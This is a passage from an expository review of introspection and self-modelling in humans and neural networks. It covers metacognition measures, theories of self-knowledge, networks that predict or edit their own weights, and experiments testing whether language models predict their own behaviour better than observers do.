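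These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Choosing between two lists of attributes is slow and deliberate, and the attributes were in plain view. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that genuine human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 can report calculating 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adding them, but if asked how she knew that 7 × 4 is 28, she can only say that it came to her. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to another factor, weak internal support for the original decision.

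Guidance may also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with the faces. Before some participants saw the switched photograph, an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping them relive the choice, asking how they had looked and decided but never why. These participants detected 80 per cent of the switches, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. However, the study had only 30 participants, and the interviewer knew which photographs were switched. The result also mainly shows that people remembered the chosen face better, and doesn't confirm that they described their decision accurately.

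### Monitoring and control

People can know that an answer is doubtful without being able to explain how they reached it. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described this kind of self-knowledge using two levels of processing. The object level does the task, such as learning French vocabulary, and the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, for example that "chien" is easy to remember and "grenouille" is not. Control passes instructions down, such as to spend more time on "grenouille". Monitoring and control are the two directions of Smith's causal connection, and the canoeist who understood the spill but capsized again had only monitoring.

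People's models of their own thinking can be very crude. Singh and colleagues cite findings that people may use shallow cues such as familiarity to judge how well they have memorised something, without any access to the memory itself. For example, a student who has read a page five times may feel sure they have memorised it only because it is familiar.

Psychologists measure how well people monitor themselves by asking them to rate their confidence in each answer. Suppose two people each get 75 of 100 questions right. Ana is confident about 60 of her correct answers and 5 of her 25 mistakes. Ben is confident about 80 per cent of his correct answers (60 of 75) and 80 per cent of his mistakes (20 of 25), so his confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Ana has higher metacognitive sensitivity, although they are equally skilled at the task.

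Comparisons are harder when skill differs. If a person's confidence simply reflects the strength of the evidence for an answer, it will separate right answers from wrong ones better on an easy task, even though monitoring has not improved. Experimenters can adjust the difficulty until everybody is right equally often. Alternatively, they can use a measure that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau published in 2012. A person's skill is represented by $d'$, which measures how well the evidence distinguishes between the possible answers. A second number, meta-$d'$, is the skill that would produce the observed confidence ratings if they used all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio of the two measures the efficiency of monitoring:

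$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, so the confidence ratings have lost some of the information that went into the answers. A ratio above 1 suggests the ratings were based partly on information that didn't go into the answers, such as evidence that arrived later.

In 2010, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and colleagues gave 32 people a visual task, adjusted so that everybody answered about 71 per cent of the trials correctly. People whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. A correlation in 32 people is weak evidence, but a 2014 study of patients with damage to this region supported the link. The patients did a visual task as well as healthy people, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether their answers were right. On a memory task,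 their confidence was as reliable as other people's. Monitoring one's own performance therefore seems partly separate from doing the task, and people may have several monitoring mechanisms rather than one.

People's confidence can be informative even if the brain doesn't represent its own reasoning. On a first-order account, the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence. In a choice between two options, people choose the one that the evidence favours, so their confidence in it should never fall below 50 per cent. But it does fall below that when people realise they have made a mistake, which often happens the moment they press a button.

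In 2017, Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a second-order account, in which confidence comes from a partly separate signal and the brain treats its own answer as further evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two signals are independent. A woman who usually gets three out of four answers right has just answered "left", but the separate signal favours "right" by nine to one. The odds that her answer was correct are

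$$\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{1}{9}=\frac{1}{3}$$

so she should have only 25 per cent confidence in it. This calculation needs a small self-model, an estimate of how reliable her own decisions are.

A first-order account can also explain why people notice mistakes, if evidence continues to arrive after the answer. Researchers have to tell the accounts apart by comparing their detailed predictions, such as whether answering itself changes confidence. A similar dispute arose over animals that seem to monitor their own uncertainty, such as monkeys that decline difficult tests. According to Singh and colleagues, progress required evidence from both behaviour and the brain.

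### Where self-knowledge could come from

The philosopher David Armstrong argued in 1968 that people have an inner sense, which perceives states of the mind much as the eyes perceive the world. To have an inner sense, a network would need a mechanism that takes its first-order activations as input and produces representations of them. If researchers could damage this mechanism without affecting the network's performance on the task itself, as in Fleming's patients, that would be good evidence of an inner sense. Singh and colleagues treat this separability as a testable sign of an inner sense, not as part of its definition.

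Peter Carruthers defends the rival view that people infer their own beliefs and decisions much as they infer other people's, but with extra evidence such as inner speech and mental images. This view easily explains the shoppers and the split-brain patients. Morris and colleagues' results are harder for it to explain, because their observers saw every choice and still did worse than the participants. Carruthers could answer that the participants also had their inner speech as evidence. To learn about its own reasoning in this way, a network would need a good understanding of minds and a record of its own behaviour. A language model's chain of thought partly provides that record.

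Other questions about the mind don't seem to require looking inward. A woman who wonders whether she believes the shop is open will think about its opening hours. If she concludes that it is open, she can say that she believes so. Alex Byrne's transparency theory explains much of self-knowledge in this way. To do the same, a network would have to reach its own view on a question, then report that view as its belief. This would give the network its conclusion but no information about how it got there, as in the imagined run of the sentence about Mrs Okafor.

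Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, much as it controls an arm using a simplified model of the arm's position and movement. Graziano argues that the model of attention leaves out the competing signals between neurons and depicts attention as a kind of mental grasp, and that people describe their awareness as the model depicts it. A transformer's attention heads move information around, but to have an attention schema, the network would also need to represent where its attention is going and use that representation to direct it.

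Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, is about which information people can report. The brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, that work without awareness. A small part of their results enters a shared workspace and becomes available for speech, memory and planning. According to Dehaene and colleagues, when a stimulus is strong enough to enter the workspace, activity suddenly grows and spreads across much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. A weaker stimulus produces only a brief local response.

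The theory fits the experiments because the shopper's preference can enter the workspace without the processing that produced it. But a workspace alone would not be enough for a network to reason about its own reasoning. Dehaene and colleagues list self-monitoring as a separate property, in which the network gathers information about itself, such as whether it has made an error, and uses it in its reasoning. They think the J-space, a set of reportable representations in the language model Claude, closely parallels a workspace, but they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

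### Reasoning without knowledge of neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and very roughly 100 trillion connections, and nobody can report the strength of even one connection by introspection. If people can nonetheless reflect on their reasoning, then doing so doesn't require access to one's own connection strengths. This analogy suggests that a neural network could have a simplified but useful model of itself, which might contain only the main steps of a calculation, the attributes that mattered in a choice, or an estimate of how often it is right.

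A self-model of this kind can be learned without introspection. Aristotle thought the brain's job was to cool the blood, yet he described forms of valid argument that people still use to check their own reasoning. He could learn these forms from other people's arguments as well as his own. A network could likewise learn its self-model from text, as long as that model matched what the network does and helped it catch its own mistakes.

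## What would make a self-model form during training?

Training favours whatever reduces a network's loss, the measure of its errors on the training data. A network with enough space and layers for a self-model may still never form one, because the self-model has to lower the loss or come along with something else that does. The two attention heads that complete the sentence about Mrs Okafor already get the answer right, so a description of what they do would take up space without lowering the loss.

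### What ordinary training rewards

Language models first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. People constantly write about what they believe, remember and guess, so a model predicts their text better if it can represent such states. But the states it learns to represent are the writers'. If a nurse writes confidently about a drug that the model has learned little about, the best prediction is still a confident sentence. Pretraining therefore teaches a model the concepts it would need for a self-model, but connecting them to its own processing would do little to improve its predictions.

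Pretraining rewards well-judged confidence. The loss for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose only two words are possible and the model's top prediction is right 70 per cent of the time. If the model gives that prediction a probability of 70 per cent, the average loss is 0.61, compared with 1.39 if it gives 99 per cent. But a model can derive good probabilities directly from the evidence for each word, without representing its own reliability.

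The pressure to form a self-model is stronger if developers later train the model to admit ignorance. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses two and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so the model benefits from a confidence signal that the rest of the network can use before it answers.

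After pretraining, developers train a model on its own outputs, for example by rewarding correct solutions. Facts about the network then affect how much reward it gets. A model that often drops minus signs gets more reward if it checks for them. But it could learn to check every sum out of habit, without representing its own weakness.

In a forum discussion of introspection experiments, one researcher proposed how training a network to either answer or admit ignorance could build a self-model out of ordinary layers. Some of the middle and later layers would come to represent confidence, perhaps based on the size of the vectors in the residual stream, and the last layers would use this to decide whether to answer. Training might also move the choice of answer to earlier layers, leaving later ones free to examine it. This is a hypothesis, and a network that linked weak evidence directly to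 "I don't know" would earn the same reward without a self-model.

### Training networks to predict their own activations

Researchers can also add self-prediction to the loss. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this with small networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) or film reviews (IMDB). Besides the scores for each class, the final layer had to output a prediction of the activations in an earlier part of the same network. The combined loss was

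$$L=w_c L_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i-a_i)^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a_i$ is one of the $n$ activations to predict, $\hat a_i$ is the prediction, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two tasks.

As in Chang and Lipson's neural quine, the weights determine both the predictions and the right answers, so training can reduce the error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the latter to make the networks simpler.

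They removed the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure, then measured simplicity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer, because a network with many weights near zero effectively uses fewer of them. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates the effective number of parameters from how the loss changes around the trained weights.

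On all three tasks, both measures were generally lower with self-prediction, and the RLCT usually fell further as $w_s$ rose. Accuracy hardly changed on the digits and improved slightly on the film reviews. But the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 hidden neurons, largely failed to learn the digits when self-prediction had 20 or 50 times its basic weight.

It is less clear that these networks modelled themselves. In the digit networks, the final layer had to predict its own inputs, so it could succeed by copying them. Premakumar and colleagues replied on the forum that the prediction weights moved towards an exact copy without reaching it. A commenter found this puzzling, because separate weights produce the class scores and copying shouldn't interfere with them.

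The same commenter described another degenerate solution, in which a network always predicts zero and learns to keep its activations small. This would be a roundabout form of activation regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large activations. Premakumar and colleagues replied with a calculation for a linear layer. If $a$ is the vector of activations, $W$ is the matrix of prediction weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $E=W-I$, the loss is $\lVert Ea\rVert^2$. The resulting change to $W$ depends on how the activations vary together, which would not affect a simple penalty on their size. They agreed that a direct comparison with activation regularisation would be worth running.

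The objection is about the activations, but this reply only explains how the prediction weights change. In the same calculation, the loss pushes the activations in the direction $-E^\top Ea$, which always shrinks them while the predictions are wrong. The final-layer weights also got smaller, which is some evidence against shrinkage being the whole explanation, because smaller activations would need larger weights to produce the same class scores. However, the scores may have shrunk too.

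Self-prediction changes the network during training, but the network never uses its prediction to classify anything, so researchers can delete the self-prediction outputs after training without changing any classification. Even if the training effect is more than regularisation, self-prediction therefore falls short of Smith's causal connection.

### Networks with a model of their own attention

Researchers inspired by Graziano's attention schema theory have built networks that use a model of their own attention. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Wilterson and Graziano reported in 2021 that an artificial agent controlled its visual attention better when it had access to a representation of that attention, and worse when they removed it.

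In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained transformer-based networks to tell apart pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, a task that made up 5 per cent of the training objective. The same internal module fed both the prediction and the adjustments to attention, so learning to predict attention could affect how the network controlled it.

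Farrell and colleagues then froze most of each network and retrained its final block to distinguish genuine recordings of another network's attention from scrambled ones. Networks trained to predict their own attention were better at this, and their attention was also easier for other networks to recognise. Pairs of them did better at painting a scene together, a task that required each to predict the other. A control experiment indicated that the benefit didn't come from the network's added complexity. Cooperation could therefore also push networks to form a self-model, because what a network learns about its own attention seems to help it predict other networks' attention.

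*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) puts a simplified model of attention inside the attention mechanism. A small component compresses the attention scores into entries from a limited, learned codebook, reconstructs the scores from these entries and adds the result to the originals. The loss penalises classification errors, poor reconstructions and a poor fit to the codebook. The paper reports higher accuracy and faster learning on images and text. The component both represents and changes attention, but it might improve results only because compression filters out noise.

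### Learning by disabling one's own parts

Predicting activations reveals little about what each part of a network contributes. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposed self-interventional learning. In this method, a system disables some of its own parts, records how its output changes, and learns to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't tried.

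For the main experiments, Tomaszewski built an artificial network of 24 components with known roles. Three were critical. Others formed redundant pairs, in which either component could do the job alone, or synergistic pairs, which worked only if both components did. If $C$ is the size of the change in output, the interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij}=C(i,j)-C(i)-C(j)$$

In a redundant pair, disabling either component has almost no effect but disabling both has a large one, so $J$ is positive. $J$ is negative for a synergistic pair, because disabling one component does as much damage as disabling both.

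The system disabled every component one at a time, then some of the 276 possible pairs. As the number of pairs it had tried rose from 4 to 56, its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.88. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the 56 pairs, the error was 0.074, so the predictions depended on matching each result to the right pair. The system detected redundancy well but could not reliably detect synergy.

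Tomaszewski then tested whether the self-model improved decisions. The system had to choose which of six pairs of components to switch off to do the least damage. Scores ranged from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst. The alternative policy had no self-model and added up the measured effects of the two components in each pair.

| Decisions that depended on | With the self-model | Adding single effects |
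|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Synergy | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All decisions | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Choosing at random scored 0.38, so using the self-model clearly helped, but its overall advantage over simple addition was too small to be statistically reliable. Tomaszewski also used learned predictions to choose repairs for image-classifying networks. This beat directly testing the same number of repairs by about half a percentage point on pictures of clothing, but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, damaged networks were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with dropout, a standard method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, than with the learned repairs. Networks can therefore learn to withstand damage without modelling it.

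The self-model in the main experiments was also a separate statistical program. The experiments show that a system can learn useful facts about an artificial network by disabling the network's parts, but the network itself stayed fixed and learned nothing. Ordinary training doesn't provide this kind of data. Even with dropout, the network receives no information about which parts are missing.

### Networks that change their own weights

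A network that rewrites its own weights might seem to need a self-model more than any other. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes such a network. Each connection has a binary address, so 20 units are enough to address a million connections. The network outputs an address and receives the weight at that address as an input. Other outputs choose a connection and change its weight. This gives the network access to its own weights that a transformer lacks, including the weights that control the reading.

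The memory needed to train such a network grows with the square of the number of connections. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment, and in a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993), he left experiments for later.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with a cheaper method. For each input, a weight matrix $W$ produces its normal output along with two vectors, a key $k$ and a query $q$, and a learning rate $\beta$. The matrix then processes both vectors, which gives $\bar v=Wk$ and $v=Wq$. Leaving out a normalising step, the update is

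$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\beta\,(v-\bar v)\,k^\top$$

This moves the matrix's response to the key towards its response to the query. If $\beta$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the new response equals $v$. Ordinary training sets only the starting weights. The matrix then changes itself as inputs arrive.

On new levels of six video games, this network scored 20.0, compared with 15.3 for a version that couldn't modify itself. A related design, in which fixed weights control the changes to other weights, scored 18.6. Self-modification helped, though much of the benefit came from simply having changeable weights. Irie and colleagues could infer little from the learning rates, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

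Later designs combine this idea with other kinds of memory. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents Hope, which joins a small self-modifying module to a larger memory with a simpler learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying module to images, where its updates were unstable unless their size was limited.

Irie and colleagues' matrix uses information about itself, because each update depends on its current response to the key. But it gets this information by running its usual computation, much as a language model can process an imagined input. It contains no description of what its weights do or why a change would help. Schmidhuber's network could read individual weights, but it would still have to learn what they meant.

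### Changing weights with and without understanding

Ordinary training adjusts billions of weights by a fixed rule, which shows that changing weights doesn't require a representation of what they do. Language models that edit their own weights are a more striking example. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave a model with 0.8 billion parameters lists of its weights and statistics about them. The model proposed edits, and an outside program kept those that improved its answers to practice questions. The best version scored 62.2 per cent on school mathematics problems, up from 11.8 per cent.

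The model showed little understanding of these edits. One of the most successful multiplied some weights by −1.979, a number the model had just read. The model said this would undo an earlier multiplication by that number, but that would have required division. It explained another edit with "The cost of one chair is $11." In one comparison on the school problems, random edits did as well as the model's own, with best scores of 32.8 and 31.9 per cent, although the model's edits did better than random ones on harder problems. The original model usually got stuck repeating itself, so any edit that broke the repetition could help a great deal. An editor that kept its original weights did about as well as one that changed along with the model it was editing.

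Understanding matters more when a fault has a particular cause. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a copy of itself with eight rows of one weight matrix replaced by noise. The copy solved none of the test problems. The model used programs to inspect the weights, found a value 1,397 times the typical size in layer 30, and correctly identified the damaged matrix. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's score to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping values in only the damaged matrix would have raised the score to 55 per cent. Smaller models in the same family could not repair their own copies.

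The 27-billion-parameter model also edited its own undamaged weights, and its best edit raised its score on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. For both tasks, tools supplied its weights and activations as data, so it could study itself as an engineer would. Studying a network this way doesn't require privileged access. Ling and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra had already improved the 0.8-billion-parameter model by analysing that model's weights in the same way.

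## Do language models know their own dispositions better than an observer does?

If a user asks a chatbot whether it gives in too easily when people disagree, it may well answer yes. That answer is often right, but anyone who had read about chatbots could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson would count a person's report as awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's. Researchers can apply this standard more strictly to language models than to people, because they can train a second model on thousands of the first model's answers and test which of the two predicts the first model's behavior more accurately.

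### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked for the next country in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they asked the model to continue the list. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". Models also had to predict whether a number they gave would be even, or whether they would choose the more profitable of two business decisions.

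The models had to reply without a chain of thought, because otherwise they could have written down the country and read off the letter. Because they had to give a letter rather than the whole answer, they also could not succeed by ignoring the word "suppose" and answering the imagined question.

Before any fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, taken from six sets of questions, and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

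The observers were other models fine-tuned on the same examples. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy, compared with Llama's own 48.5 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's own 49.4 per cent. Because each model did better on itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than its observers did.

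The models could also predict how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second letter is then "a" 70 per cent of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" just as often. On a test of this kind, Llama's predictions were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and its observer's by 21.3. The training examples had contained only the most likely answer, so Llama could not have learned these frequencies from them directly. But the observer's predictions were better calibrated than Llama's own on questions about which side Llama would take in an ethical choice.

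### Changed behaviour and longer answers

A model that had only memorised facts about itself would be wrong once its behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to questions outside the new training set. None of the new examples asked how it would answer a hypothetical question, so it had no direct training in updating its predictions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

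Llama's results were weaker. On average, its predictions also matched the new behaviour more often than the old, at 30.4 per cent versus 19.5 per cent. But when it predicted whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be among certain options, 69.6 per cent of its predictions still matched the old behaviour.

Models could predict only the very beginning of their answers. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answer correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, the second 15.1 per cent and the third 8.6 per cent. In earlier experiments, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of a story's main character, the length of an answer or the verdict of a film review. They also failed to predict whether an answer would be correct and whether they would change it if the user asked "Are you sure?"

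Training models to predict their own behavior didn't improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones can do more steps without writing them down, so they may be able to predict more of an answer.

### Describing a trained trait

In other experiments, researchers ask models about a general tendency instead of a single answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, report that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, and then asked the models about it. The models could often describe the behaviour even though the training examples never described it and the later conversation contained no examples of it.

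Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied how much a model has to change for this to happen. They used three of Betley's cases. One model learned to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one, another learned to write insecure code, and others learned to play a game in which they had to get somebody to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models, for instance, whether they preferred risk or safety, or which word they wanted the user to say.

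The researchers fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds a small correction to its output. In the smallest version, the correction for an input $x$ is

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $\alpha$ is a constant. The correction always lies along $b$, and the input affects only its size and sign. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, training adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

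One such correction in a single layer was nearly as effective as larger corrections throughout the network. Bozoukov and colleagues could then replace it with a fixed vector, which they added to the activations whatever the input was. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
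| Larger corrections in all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One small correction in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One fixed vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A fixed vector can't contain a record of the model's choices. The simplest explanation is that the vector pushes the model towards risk in general, which makes the model more likely both to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked about itself. The choice and the report would then have a common cause, and the model would not have to examine its own behaviour. Its report would depend on its internal state, but so do the reports of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule.

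The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. Using one in place of the other produced correct descriptions in only 10 to 22 per cent of cases. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models have separate forms of self-awareness for different subjects. This doesn't quite follow, because each vector also carries the trait itself. Two unrelated traits would need different vectors even if the same mechanism later in the network produced the descriptions of both.

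### Reporting the weights behind a decision

"Risk" is a one-word answer. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each of them random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the product. A customer chose the option with the higher score

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

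where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it. If Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −90 for floor area, he likes cramped flats with high ceilings.

GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per customer and never saw the weights. The weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those that explained the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, these correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports weren't just sensible guesses about what people like.

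Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the customers. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. Reports also improved for 100 new customers whose preferences the researchers had never trained into the models. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

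Unlike Morris and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare these reports with an observer's. An observer could calculate the weights from GPT-4o's choices, as the researchers did. The experiment therefore shows that the models' reports were fairly accurate, but not that the models had any advantage over an observer.

### Judging grammar

The observers in Binder and colleagues' study were quite different models from the ones they predicted. Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because any model's guesses resemble its own behaviour more than they resemble another model's. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that takes this into account. They compared 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their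 training.

Their first experiment was about grammar. Take the sentences "The keys to the cabinet are here" ($S_1$) and "The keys to the cabinet is here" ($S_2$). A model's direct preference for the first is

$$\Delta=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-twin.

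In two experiments, language models showed no better knowledge of their own dispositions than an observer would have. The first tested their knowledge of grammar in two ways, by asking them questions and by measuring the probabilities they assigned to text. The models were usually right by both methods, but the correlation between the methods never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. The second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for random sequences of words with no correct continuation.

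The main analysis tested whether a model predicted itself better than its similarity to other models would suggest. This is a severe test, because even a model that simulated itself perfectly would fail it. Its answers would be identical to its own direct preferences, so they would match another model's preferences exactly as closely as the two models resembled each other. But perfect simulation would also make the correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences close to 1, and the observed correlations were too low for that. These models were not trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly without such training, so the two studies are compatible.

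### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words. If one word is $r$ times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$. For example, if two candidate words have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1, $r$ is 4. A temperature of 0.5 raises the ratio to 16, or about 94 to 6 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 2, or about 67 to 33 per cent.

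The program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next word. No layer receives the setting, so it can affect later forward passes only by changing which words are chosen.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) examined two self-reports from Google's Gemini. They first asked it to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini couldn't have done, and they dismissed it as an imitation of human writers. They then asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its own temperature setting was high or low. When it answered correctly, they accepted the answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence and, through it,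 the report.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four newer models and changed the instructions. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and others asked for a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

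The researchers also showed the sentences to other models. The model that wrote a sentence was no better at judging its temperature than a different model was, and neither did better than chance. The models seem to have judged their own sentences as they would any other text, based on what high-temperature text generally looks like.

### Which observer counts?

The dispute is partly about definitions. Comșa and Shanahan call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They deliberately don't require privileged access, because some accounts of human introspection don't require it either. If people understand themselves with the same abilities they use to understand others, a model that reads its own sentence is doing something similar.

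Song and colleagues reply with the example of a sleeping man. A researcher takes his temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and he correctly reports that he has a fever. His internal state caused an accurate report, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection has to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, call the two definitions "thin" and "thick".

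The stricter definitions differ in what they allow the observer to do. Binder and colleagues compare a model with an observer that is a stronger model with the same training data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), by Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, limits the observer to the model's inputs and outputs, as Singh and colleagues' standard does.

Song and colleagues argue that a model isn't introspecting when it judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote, because an outsider could prompt the model and judge the sentence too. But an outsider could also ask Llama for the next country and read off the second letter. This would take about as much computation as Llama's own prediction and be far more accurate. By this definition, Llama's self-prediction doesn't seem to count as introspection either, although Song and colleagues cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged access.

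A model's prediction about its own behavior adds nothing if people can easily run the model and watch what it does. The prediction could be valuable for situations that people can't stage safely or realistically, but they can't check it in those situations either.

### Simulation, stored facts or general knowledge

General knowledge about language models is enough to explain the reports about temperature. It doesn't explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, since GPT-4o also had plenty of general knowledge and thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour. It also doesn't explain how fine-tuned models reported the random weights for Macbeth's preferences in flats, since models without fine-tuning couldn't guess them.

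A model could also have stored facts about itself. Binder and colleagues argue that such a model should have predicted itself well from the start, and theirs did not. But untrained models refused to answer about half of the questions about imagined behaviour, and the researchers counted each refusal as a mistake, which weakens this argument. The experiment with changed behaviour is better evidence against this explanation, because stored facts would have become outdated. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour. Llama's failure to update on multiple-choice questions suggests that it relied partly on something stored.

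Stored facts or a common cause are more plausible explanations than simulation for how models report their trained traits and decision weights. Simulating one choice between two flats would show a model which flat it would choose, but not how much weight it gives to ceiling height. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect. This can't fully explain the results for the new customers, because the models hadn't been trained on those customers' preferences. But a model that believes a certain customer would want a quiet flat can use that belief both to choose a flat and to report the preference. This is similar to Byrne's transparency theory, which says people report their beliefs by thinking about the world.

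Simulation by reuse, in which the network processes the imagined question as it would a real one, fits Binder's results best. It explains why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour, and why they were much worse for the second word, which the model would normally produce in another forward pass. But Llama could correctly predict the second letter of its own answer by thinking of a country and giving that country's second letter, even if it treated the question as one about countries rather than about itself.

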